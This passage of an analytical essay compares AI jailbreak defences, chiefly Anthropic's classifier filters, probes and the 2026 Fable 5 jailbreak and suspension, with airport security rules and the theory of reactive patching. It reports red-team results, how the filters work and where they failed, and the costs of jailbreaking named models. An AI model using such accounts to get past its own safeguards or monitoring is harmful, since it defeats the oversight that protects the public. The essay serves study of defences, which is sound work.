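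A language model without refusal training then wrote many requests and answers in each category, and the researchers used these to train two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the model's answer after each new token (a word or part of a word). The second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful and cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

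The training data did include past attacks. The researchers rewrote some examples using known jailbreak techniques and had a model invent more attacks from descriptions of such techniques. But the written categories determined what counted as harmful, so the filters could in principle catch a forbidden answer even when the technique that produced it was new. The American government made a similar change in 2017 when it replaced its laptop ban with a general standard for screening electronic devices.

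To test a prototype, the company invited 405 people, some experienced at this kind of work, to look for universal jailbreaks. Participants had to get answers to ten dangerous questions and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers counted only answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best result was six out of ten.

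One report at first looked like a completely successful jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming mistake meant the system could still send up to 128 more tokens to the user. The researchers attributed this to the system around the classifier rather than the classifier itself, which is correct but would have made no difference to an attacker. GAO criticized body scanner tests for measuring the machine and leaving out the officer, and the same criticism would apply to a test of the classifier alone. Anthropic found the mistake only because outsiders had tested the whole system.

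The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so the researchers built a more selective version aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it stopped more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts held out of its training, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. On real traffic, it raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, which on a service with 100 million requests a day would mean 380,000 extra refusals, nearly all of them presumably for innocent people. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

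The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore spent on a version of the system that was not practical. The low refusal rate came from a different, practical version, which the researchers tested only with automated attacks.

### The 2026 version

Anthropic published a successor a year later, after further testing had shown how to beat the first design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that some attacks had succeeded because the filters checked the prompt and the answer separately, and each could look innocent alone even though the two were plainly harmful together.

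The researchers built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt, rather than adding examples of these attacks to the training data. Like the shoe rule, the classifier was a response to particular attacks, but it removed the blind spot they all exploited. It cost about 50 per cent more to run than the old pair of filters.

The system used two stages to reduce running costs. A small classifier checked everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a better one. Airport screening used to work in much the same way, with a metal detector for everyone and a closer search for a few. Because the small classifier could only send requests for a second check and not refuse them, it could be set to flag them on weaker evidence.

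The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which needs even less computation. As a language model writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimate of whether the exchange is harmful. Because the model has to compute the internal numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

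The probe was awkward to train because the labels applied to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. To keep the probe from flagging harmless openings, the researchers gave most weight in training to the points where its harm scores were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

When the probe's score is high enough, a full classifier also checks the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55 per cent and the classifier's at 45 per cent. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the pair missed fewer attacks than either did alone. The probe and an ordinary classifier were also less likely to make the same mistakes than two ordinary classifiers were.

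People again tried to break each version, this time by getting it to answer eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
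|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the older filters added about a quarter to the cost of running a model, as they did in 2025, the final version would add less than 1 per cent. The researchers also stress that the refusal rate fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 comes from the 2025 paper. Their own figure for the older filters is 0.073 per cent, so the like-for-like fall is about a third.

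It is less certain how much harder the final version is to break. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Per attempt, that is about a quarter of the older filters' rate. But if the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a result at least that good about one time in seven. For all three newer versions combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, the probability is about one in 20. These calculations also treat the attempts as independent and equally skilful, though the researchers changed the questions and the payments during testing.

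The paper's main result is that no attack on the final version got all eight answers in comparable detail. Four attacks on the older filters had done so, after 27 hours on average. But an attack that gets six or seven of the eight answers still works on most of the questions, so it would be a universal jailbreak by the usual definition, which the paper gives in a footnote.

Nobody in the paid programme found an attack on the intermediate version that produced answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. When testers fail to find a universal jailbreak, the filter may be strong, or the people able to break it may not have taken part.

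Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful. The researchers tried two jailbreaks on difficult science questions, which Claude Opus 4 normally answered correctly 74 per cent of the time. With one jailbreak it scored 32 per cent, and with the other 49 per cent. An amateur who cannot tell good answers from bad would get little use from such a model. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could probably find others that lower its accuracy less.

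### How much effort experts need

Most of this evidence comes from a company testing its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested safeguards from several leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

However, the effort needed had increased a great deal. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one. The Institute expected a novice to take far longer.

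The experts broke the earlier system with a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. This is a good case for patching. Finding a jailbreak may take days, but copying a published one takes minutes, so leaving it unpatched removes most of the protection. A patch may not stop an expert, but everyone else would have to find a new jailbreak themselves.

Seven hours is still only a working day, and the comparison covers just two systems in one of the best-defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily in other subjects, and sometimes the model answered without one. Basic, widely available techniques also worked on some recent models.

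More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The Institute concluded that how strong the safeguards were depended mostly on how much work the company had put into them.

By the following summer the gap between companies was still wide. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It put the cost at less than $300 for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some of the developers already used, which suggests that the weaker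 companies did not need to wait for new research.

This also limits how much a patch can protect the public. If Fable 5 refuses to help, an attacker can try a less well-guarded model, just as an attacker can board at an airport without body scanners. Open-weight models are the extreme case because anyone can download them, cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer. The Institute therefore sees safeguards on the leading models partly as a way to give governments and companies time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widespread.

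### The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of cyber-defence partners, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because of a single jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the order, argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions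 of people could use, and that the same standard would essentially stop every company from releasing new models.

Anthropic had strong evidence that this jailbreak did little harm. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was hardly a neutral judge, but others could repeat this test. According to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), agencies in the department behind the order had tested the model and approved it days before its release.

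Officials may have worried less about these vulnerabilities than about what else the technique might unlock. That would have been reasonable, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the model's most dangerous abilities. But the right response would then have been to test how far the technique could go, which the government and the company spent the next two weeks doing.

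Anthropic trained an improved classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Anthropic said government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

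The 99 per cent figure applies to the technique that Amazon reported. It does not show how well the classifier would do against an attacker who changed the technique, which is the harder of the two tests that Peng and colleagues used. Anthropic may have run such a test, but its announcement gives no result.

This patch added to a much broader defence. Anthropic had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters may then reach only material in the margin. Anthropic believes this happened here and with every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to then. The 100 ml limit on liquids is similarly meant to keep the harm small even when the search fails.

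A wide margin annoys users, but the company had found a way to reduce the annoyance. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. A programmer whose harmless request sets off the filter gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had reduced such switches for biology questions by about 85 per cent. That update relaxed a different filter, so it does not show that the company had solved the problem of false alarms in programming.

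Anthropic said on 12 June that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company at present, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make all but narrow jailbreaks hard to develop, and to notice and shut down any that succeeded. To help with this, it had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, at some cost to its business. Without such records, it could not do much of the monitoring needed to respond quickly.

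The dispute also showed that nobody had agreed on which jailbreaks were serious. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began to draft a common severity scale. Under the proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities beyond those of existing tools, works for many tasks, takes little effort to turn into a real attack, and is easy for others to find.

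According to Anthropic, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first two measures. A scale like this could help a company decide which gap to close first, and might prevent a recall over a trivial one. But a score can go out of date, because a technique that takes an expert a week to find becomes easy to obtain once someone posts it online. The companies that drew up the scale also have a commercial interest in low scores, so it matters who applies it.

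### Waiting for better filters

By the autumn, Anthropic had decided that patching its filters was not enough for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published on 30 November that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". In the same passage, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he added that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches.

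In June, the government suspended Fable 5 because of one known jailbreak, and the model came back after Anthropic blocked that jailbreak. In the autumn, by contrast, Anthropic held back models that the public had never used, without waiting for reports of jailbreaks, because it judged the filters too weak for what those models could do. The European Commission had made a similar choice in 2024, when it restored the 100 ml limit until it could trust its new scanners.

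In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. A company that believes this has a reason to wait for better filters, since the same model can be fairly safe or very dangerous depending on its safeguards. He also thinks laws should require companies to assess risks and submit to testing and audits. His company has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, similar access to its models as its own employees have.

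The pause was voluntary and bound only Anthropic. It did not cover models already on the market, for which the company still depends on existing filters and patches. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no refusal rate, number of testing hours or other measure that the classifiers have to meet. Without one, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the filters are good enough when the company starts releasing new models again.

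## Whether answering each attack in turn can work against an opponent who adapts

Anthropic had a new filter in place 18 days after the government suspended Fable 5. Airport authorities have sometimes reacted to an attack faster than that and sometimes taken years. The table compares the main cases and the ban on small blades that followed the hijackings of 11 September 2001.

| Attack and rule | Earlier warning | Time from attack to rule | Object or class | Later use of the method | Status in December 2026 |
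|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings, 1968–72: search of every passenger | First US hijacking, 1961 | Under two months from the Southern Airways hijacking | Class: weapons | Yes, but less often | In force |
| Lockerbie, 1988: inspection of checked bags | Denver, 1955; Air India, 1985 | 14 years for all bags in the US | Class: explosives | Yes, attempted in Sydney, 2017 | In force |
| September 2001: ban on small blades | Threat to crash a hijacked airliner into a reactor, 1972 | Days | Object | No US airliner seized since | In force for knives; small scissors allowed since 2005 |
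| Shoe bomb, 2001: shoe removal | None known | Nearly five years for the general rule | Object | None known | Ended July 2025 |
| Liquids plot, 2006: limits on liquids | Flight 434, 1994 | Hours for the ban, seven weeks for the limit | Class: liquids and gels | None known on flights to the US | In force in the US; eased at many European airports |
| Underwear bomb, 2009: body scanners | Two Russian airliners, 2004 | Three months for the larger order | Class: anything under clothing | Yes, redesigned bomb in 2012 | In use |
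| Printer bombs, 2010: cartridge ban, then cargo data | Lockerbie bomb in a cassette player | Ten days, then nearly eight years | Object, then class | Yes, dangerous parcels in 2017 and 2024 | Cargo data rule in force, extended in 2025 |
| Laptop bomb, 2016: cabin ban on large electronics | Lockerbie bomb in a cassette player | 13 months | Object | None known since the ban | Ended July 2017; a screening standard replaced it |
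| Sydney plot, 2017: checks on powders | Printer bombs, also sent by air freight | 11 months | Class: larger amounts of powder | None known | Not repealed as of 2025 |
| Parcel fires, 2024: more data on senders | Printer bombs, 2010 | 16 months | Class: all cargo bound for the US | Tracker parcels in 2025, allegedly as preparation | In force |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, 2026: retrained classifier | Testers had jailbroken every system they tried | 18 days from the suspension | One technique | Not published | In use |

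Only the shoe bomb came without much warning. In every other case somebody had already used or threatened something similar, sometimes decades earlier. The authorities often knew about a weakness before the attack but acted afterwards, when the public would accept the inconvenience and Congress would pay.

Bans were the fastest rules to put in place, since an officer can take away a bottle or a knife without a new machine. Two of the rules aimed at a single kind of object, one for shoes and one for laptops, have ended, while the rules that cover a whole class of threats have mostly lasted. In at least four cases, attackers went back to the same method, often by a route the rule did not cover.

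### What one patch is worth

Suppose an attacker has three ways to destroy an airliner, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and he picks the best. A new screening rule cuts the first probability to 0.05. He switches to the second method, so his chance of success falls only to 0.4. If another rule reduces the second method's probability by the same factor, his chance falls to 0.1.

Against an attacker like this, a patch is worth what the attacker loses by switching from the blocked method to the next-best one. The first patch was worth 0.1 and the second 0.3, but the second would have been worth nothing on its own, because the attacker would have used the first method anyway. Judging each patch separately can therefore be misleading.

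This attacker knows all the probabilities and can switch methods without difficulty, which is often unrealistic. If he chose at random, the first patch would cut his average chance of success from 33 per cent to 18 per cent. If he could manage only the first method, the patch would cut his chance from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. Many of the hijackers around 1970 were limited to one method in this way, because no other crime would get them to Cuba. This may be why the evidence that they switched to other attacks is weak.

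The next-best method may also do less harm. Suppose the first method would kill 200 people if it succeeded and the second would kill 20. Before the patch, an attacker using the first method would kill 100 people on average. Afterwards he would kill at most ten on average with either method. The patch has then cut average deaths by 90 per cent, although the attacker can still choose a method that works 40 per cent of the time.

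### How good the next-best method is

Bruce Schneier thinks a terrorist's next-best method is nearly always good enough. In *Economist Debates*, a written exchange with Kip Hawley, Schneier (2012) argued that making terrorists change one part of their plan does not make anyone safer, because there are hundreds of possible tactics and millions of possible targets. He allowed that protecting against particular plots might work if there were only a dozen tactics and a hundred targets.

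Schneier's main evidence is the sequence of attacks. Officers screened for guns and bombs, so the hijackers of 2001 used box cutters. Officers confiscated box cutters, so the next attacker hid explosives in his shoes. Later plots used liquid explosives, then bombs hidden in underwear, then bombs hidden in printer cartridges. Schneier had described the first part of this sequence in an earlier essay, *A Fetishistic Approach to Security*, and predicted there that terrorists would move on from liquids to something else.

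Attackers did change their methods, but the dates don't fit very well with the idea that each new rule prompted the next method. TSA had no general rule on shoes when the liquids plotters made their plans, and Ramzi Yousef had used a liquid bomb almost twelve years earlier. The women who blew up two Russian airliners in 2004, before anyone limited liquids, were suspected of hiding bombs under their clothes. The group that sent bombs hidden in printers in 2010 went back to an underwear bomb in 2012. A shoe bomb is also no substitute for a box cutter if the aim is to seize the aircraft.

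Attackers seem to have had several methods available at once, and to have switched between them for their own reasons as well as because of the rules. This weakens Schneier's account of cause and effect but supports his broader view that a determined group has alternatives.

Jeffrey Price replies that even crude screening deters attackers, as it seems to have done in 1973. Schneier accepts more of this than his slogans suggest. In the same debate, he argued that the screening in place before September 2001 had forced Abdulmutallab to build an unreliable bomb, and that Richard Reid had failed in the same way. If so, the old checks had blocked the best method, and the next best was much worse.

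Yousef's 1994 attack is a problem for this argument, because he took a bomb with a timer into the cabin of Flight 434 and it worked. Perhaps the screening in Manila was poor that day, but the older checks evidently did not force every bomber to use a bad design. Schneier also wants airports to screen all checked bags and airport workers. The United States began inspecting every checked bag only after September 2001, so the system he recommends is more than a return to the old one.

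Price's example has a different weakness. Before 1973 most passengers boarded without any search, so universal screening closed off an extremely easy method of attack. That is a good argument for having a checkpoint, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to add a fifth or sixth rule. Schneier and Price disagree more about how much to add to a basic search than about whether to search passengers.

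### One try or a thousand

Some attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attacks (p = 0.001) therefore works very well against a bomber who gets one chance, but someone who can type a thousand prompts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

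Jailbreak attempts are not really independent. A thousand copies of one failed prompt will mostly fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's 2026 filters. At that rate, a thousand attempts would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one, though someone with automated tools could make far more.

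What happens to an attacker who fails also matters. As Schneier pointed out, someone caught with a gun or a bomb faces the police, so terrorists cannot plan on trying again. Someone caught with a knife or a large bottle usually just loses it and can come back another day. Suppose officers find either kind of item 90 per cent of the time. A man with a gun gets only one try, with a 10 per cent chance of getting it on board, while a man who brings a knife on 20 different days has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

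The same detection rate can be much less useful for a knife than for a gun, as Schneier argued, because officers only confiscate the knife and its carrier can try again. But his conclusion that anything short of perfect detection is ineffective for such items is too strong. Each attempt needs another ticket, and attackers who must act on a fixed date cannot keep trying until screeners miss the item.

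The same reasoning explains why AI companies need to watch accounts as well as prompts. A user whose prompts each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of working will succeed eventually if nothing happens when they fail. If each failure carries a 1 per cent risk of a permanent ban, his chance of succeeding before he is banned is about 9 per cent. With ten accounts it rises to about 61 per cent, so bans do little good unless the company can tell when someone has come back under another name.

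AI companies can also repair their defences much faster than TSA, which needed years to install body scanners. A company can retrain a filter, test it on recorded attacks and ordinary conversations, and install it for all its users within weeks. This speed doesn't help with open-weight models, because an attacker with his own copy never receives the repair and can try as often as he likes without anyone seeing his failures.

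In both fields, nearly all the people inconvenienced are innocent. TSA officers seized 6.4 million items from 760 million travellers in 2007, or about one for every 120 travellers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. airport security seizures drop* (2008). Hardly any of the owners can have been terrorists. Anthropic's 2026 filters refused about one request in 2,000, and most users who are refused lose less than a traveller who misses a flight.

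Schneier put the average extra wait at American airports in 2004 at 19.5 minutes per passenger, and valued the total time lost at $10 billion a year. He also estimated that 500 more people died on the roads each year because travellers drove instead of flying. If that figure is right, the added security would have to prevent the loss of nearly two aircraft as full as Flight 253 every year to offset those deaths. However, some of those travellers probably drove because they were afraid of flying, and shorter queues would not have changed that.

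Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, considers the lines in front of the checkpoint the part of the process most exposed to attack (Santana and Grantham-Philips, 2025, *Airport security is poised to finally move on from post-9/11 era*). A rule that slows the search makes these lines longer, so it protects aircraft but leaves more people exposed while they wait.

### When reacting is good enough

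In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, the computer scientists Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) used a formal result to question the common view that a good defender has to anticipate attacks rather than react to them. They describe a system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as breaking into a company's web server and then moving from there to its database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and the more he spends on a step, the more it costs the attacker to use. The attacker's profit is the value of everything he reaches minus the cost of getting there.

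The reactive defender starts knowing nothing about the system. After each attack he sees which steps the attacker took and shifts some of his budget towards them, so frequently used steps end up with more protection. He must not shift too much at once, because moving everything to the steps used in the last attack would leave the others unprotected. The attacker can see exactly how the defender has divided his budget before choosing where to strike.

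Barth and colleagues compare this defender with a planner who knows the whole system in advance and chooses the best possible fixed defence. They prove that, over many attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds his average profit against the planner by at most

B√(ln N / 2T) + B(ln N + m) / T

where B is the budget, N is the number of steps, T is the number of attacks and m reflects how easy the steps are to defend. With 100 steps and m equal to 1, the limit is slightly more than the whole budget after ten attacks, about 5 per cent of it after a thousand and 0.5 per cent after 100,000.

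A defender who reacts to attacks can do better than a planner who has to guess what attackers want. Suppose a museum has ten doors, and thieves care only about the coins behind one of them. A head of security who doesn't know this will spread her guards evenly and put only a tenth of them at that door. If she responds to break-ins instead, she will soon learn which door needs them, but the museum has to be able to withstand the first few thefts.

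The proof relies on conditions that mostly don't hold for airports. The defender needs many attacks to learn from, but the table lists only 11 cases in more than half a century, which is so few that the guarantee is useless. The defender must also be able to survive each attack. Barth and colleagues had in mind losses such as stolen credit card numbers, and they write that reacting is ill suited to catastrophic attacks because there is no next round in which to use the lesson. A country can survive the loss of an airliner, but few people would accept several such losses in order to learn what attackers prefer.

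The defender also has to be able to move his budget freely. TSA can send officers to another checkpoint, but it cannot turn a body scanner into a parcel scanner. It may also be unable to stop screening for one threat so that officers can look harder for another.

Jailbreaks fit the conditions better. A company may see hundreds of thousands of attempts, provided it keeps records and recognises the successful ones, and it can shift effort easily. Most jailbreaks are also survivable, but one that helps somebody make a biological weapon might not be. So reacting to each attack may be good enough for most misuse of AI but not for the kind that companies worry about most. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer never sees the attacks.

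The theorem does not cover patching in the narrow sense either. Barth and colleagues assume that each bit of spending makes an attack a bit more expensive, whereas a patch does nothing until it is finished and then closes one gap completely. They write that short-sighted bug-chasing is probably ineffective. They advise considering all past attacks, with less weight on older ones, and not overreacting to the latest. The ban on large printer cartridges was such an overreaction. The cargo data programme came out of the same attack but applies to any parcel, so it is closer to what they recommend.

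### Doors, passengers and intelligence

The hijackers of September 2001 got into the cockpits, overpowered the pilots and flew three of the four aircraft into buildings. A reinforced door that stays locked during the flight makes this much harder whether the attacker has a box cutter, a ceramic knife or a gun, so he gains little by switching weapons. This is a big advantage over a screening rule that targets one weapon and leaves him free to use the next-best one.

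But a locked cockpit door stops only attackers who need to reach the controls. It does not protect against a bomb, and it created a new danger by letting one pilot lock out the other. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Passengers are a more flexible defence. Before September 2001 the usual advice was to cooperate with hijackers, because people expected them to make demands rather than crash the plane. On United Flight 93 the passengers learned what the hijackers intended and fought back, and anyone who tries to seize an airliner now has to expect resistance. Price told Rahmanan that Schneier gives passengers too much credit, because they may never realise a hijacking is under way and future attackers could have guns or explosives instead of knives.

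The record of bombings supports Price. Passengers could overpower Reid and Abdulmutallab only because the men's bombs failed to explode, and they had no chance to stop Yousef, who got off the plane before his bomb exploded.

Intelligence is the broadest of these defences. It exposed the liquids plot, the printer bombs, the redesigned underwear bomb and, after the plotters' first attempt failed, the Sydney plot. Schneier (2009), in *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?*, observed that the police would have arrested the liquids plotters whatever target or explosive they had chosen. Yet intelligence agencies failed to stop Reid, the bombers of the two Russian airliners, Abdulmutallab, the laptop bomber on Flight 159 and the people who sent the parcels in 2024. Intelligence therefore succeeded in four of nine cases, but the sample is small and probably omits some plots that never became public.

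Schneier wants the government to cut airport security back and spend the savings on intelligence, investigation and emergency response. But a second line of defence is valuable when the first is unreliable. If intelligence uncovers half of all plots and checkpoints stop half of the rest, a quarter get through. To do as well without checkpoints, intelligence would have to uncover three quarters of all plots. Schneier does not estimate how much that would cost or say whether more money could achieve it.

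A screening rule that complicates a plot also gives the police more time to notice it, as Hawley argued for the liquids limit.

An AI company's filter that checks the model's answers is roughly like a cockpit door, because it can block a dangerous answer whatever trick produced it. Monitoring user accounts for suspicious patterns is more like intelligence work.

### What an absence of attacks shows

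In the *Economist* debate, Hawley argued that the security measures had succeeded because more than six billion passengers had arrived safely since September 2001. The Cato Institute's *Debating TSA's Effectiveness* notes that he made this claim repeatedly. Schneier replied that the six billion passengers who arrived before September 2001 had been just as safe without the extra measures.

Schneier is right about this, because attacks on airliners are so rare that long quiet periods are likely with or without any particular rule. If nobody has tried to bomb an airliner with a shoe since 2001, the rule may have deterred people, they may have preferred another method, or hardly anyone may have wanted to do it. The record would look the same in each case. It is even harder to interpret when authorities adopt several measures together, as the United States did in early 1973.

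Schneier's own evidence has a similar problem. He wrote in 2012 that TSA had not caught a single terrorist, and that its list of the ten best catches of 2011 did not include one. The top catch was a passenger with explosives, which officers found only on his return flight after missing them on the way out. That case is good evidence that officers miss things. The absence of terrorists among the catches doesn't show that screening fails, because if screening deterred perfectly, terrorists would stay away and officers would never catch any.

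The effects of relaxing a rule are also hard to judge. In December 2005, TSA let passengers carry small scissors and tools again. No onboard security incidents involving them had been reported by February 2007, but GAO warned that this did not rule out future ones. GAO also could not tell whether the change had helped officers find explosives, because TSA had made other screening changes at about the same time.

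TSA could learn much more from events that happen often. For example, it could change a rule at half of its airports, chosen at random, and compare how many hidden test bombs officers find in each group. This would show whether the rule helps or hinders the search, though it would not measure deterrence. GAO recommended in 2007 that TSA evaluate proposed changes more rigorously, but found in 2015 that TSA had still not done so consistently.

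### Scissors, knives and the difficulty of repeal

Banning small blades made sense after September 2001, since hijackers had just used them to kill thousands of people. Reinforced cockpit doors then removed much of the reason for the ban. TSA accepted this argument about scissors, and in December 2005 it allowed pointed scissors with blades of up to four inches and tools of up to seven inches so that officers could concentrate on explosives. Schneier recalled in the debate that a spokesman for the flight attendants' union had warned of "blood running in the aisles".

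That did not happen, but the change also saved officers little time. GAO calculated that each officer had been spending about a minute a day, less than 1 per cent of their time, searching for sharp objects other than knives and box cutters. Passengers benefited more. SecurityInfoWatch reported that the number of items seized fell from 16 million in 2005 to 6.4 million in 2007, partly because the rules were looser and partly because travellers understood them better. One rule dropped was a ban on lighters, which Congress had ordered in 2004 and effectively reversed two years later.

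TSA tried to do the same for knives in March 2013. John Pistole, then head of the agency, announced that from 25 April passengers could carry folding knives with blades of up to 2.36 inches (six centimetres), which would bring the American rule closer to international guidance. Lowy (2013) reported in *Feds delay policy to allow small knives on planes* that officers were confiscating about 2,000 small folding knives every day. TSA's analysts thought that allowing them would not raise the overall risk of losing an aircraft, and that officers would find more bombs if they could ignore small knives.

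The airlines' trade group supported the plan, but flight attendants fought it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flight attendants cry foul as TSA says some knives OK* (2013), Stacy Martin, who led the flight attendants' union at Southwest Airlines, agreed that a small knife was less of a threat to a pilot behind a locked door. Martin said it was still a real threat to everyone in the cabin.

That objection was reasonable. According to GAO, TSA itself had rated small knives a high risk for certain attacks on passengers and crew. In 2001 the ban was meant to stop hijackers from taking over the aircraft, but by 2013 it mainly protected the people in the cabin from one another. The flight attendants had found a good new use for the ban, which is one way a rule can outlast its original purpose.

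In Congress, 133 members signed a letter against the plan. TSA postponed the change three days before it was due to begin and abandoned it on 5 June, after it had trained its officers. Union representatives believed Pistole had given in to pressure from Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes*.

TSA had prepared badly for the dispute over its plan to stop screening for small knives. It told the main flight attendants' union about the plan in November 2012, during a phone call mostly about something else, and did not consult its own advisory committee on aviation security before the announcement. GAO also found that TSA had not tested whether the change would help officers detect more explosives. Of the 35 officers GAO interviewed, 25 did not think it would. Several said they would have to open bags to measure blades, because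 it is hard to judge a knife's exact size on an X-ray image.

As a result, a passenger can take scissors with a four-inch blade on board, but not a pocket knife with a two-inch one. This difference is hard to defend as a judgement about danger and is better explained by politics. TSA published the scissors rule two weeks before it took effect, whereas opponents of the knife plan had seven weeks to organise.

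Officials have an incentive to keep a rule even when nobody campaigns for it. If the rule is useless, many travellers each lose a little time or a pocket knife, but few of them will know whom to blame. An official who drops a rule will be blamed if anyone again uses the method it was meant to stop, even if the rule would not have stopped them, and will have no figures to offer in defence if TSA never tested it. An AI company has more reason to loosen an annoying filter, because it can measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks and its users can switch to a competitor.

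An expiry date would help with emergency rules. During the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, TSA banned liquids in the cabin on flights between the United States and Russia, but only from 6 February to 6 March. The liquids ban of August 2006 had no end date. On the day it began, Schneier wrote in *New Airline Security Rules* that the restrictions did not seem ridiculous as short-term measures, given how little anyone knew about the plot. He objected to what TSA did about liquids afterwards.

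The limit that replaced the ban may last much longer. Price estimated in July 2025 that it could take another decade or more to install CT scanners at every American airport, according to Santana and Grantham-Philips. He also thought TSA needed to study any change to the liquids rule much more carefully than the change to the shoe rule. The inspector general's warning about the scanners a few weeks later gave that view some support.

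TSA is also relaxing a restriction that dates from 2001. Its Gateside programme will let people without tickets go through security to see relatives off or meet them at the gate. ABC11, a television station in North Carolina, reported in September 2026 that TSA expected the programme to take about a year to introduce.
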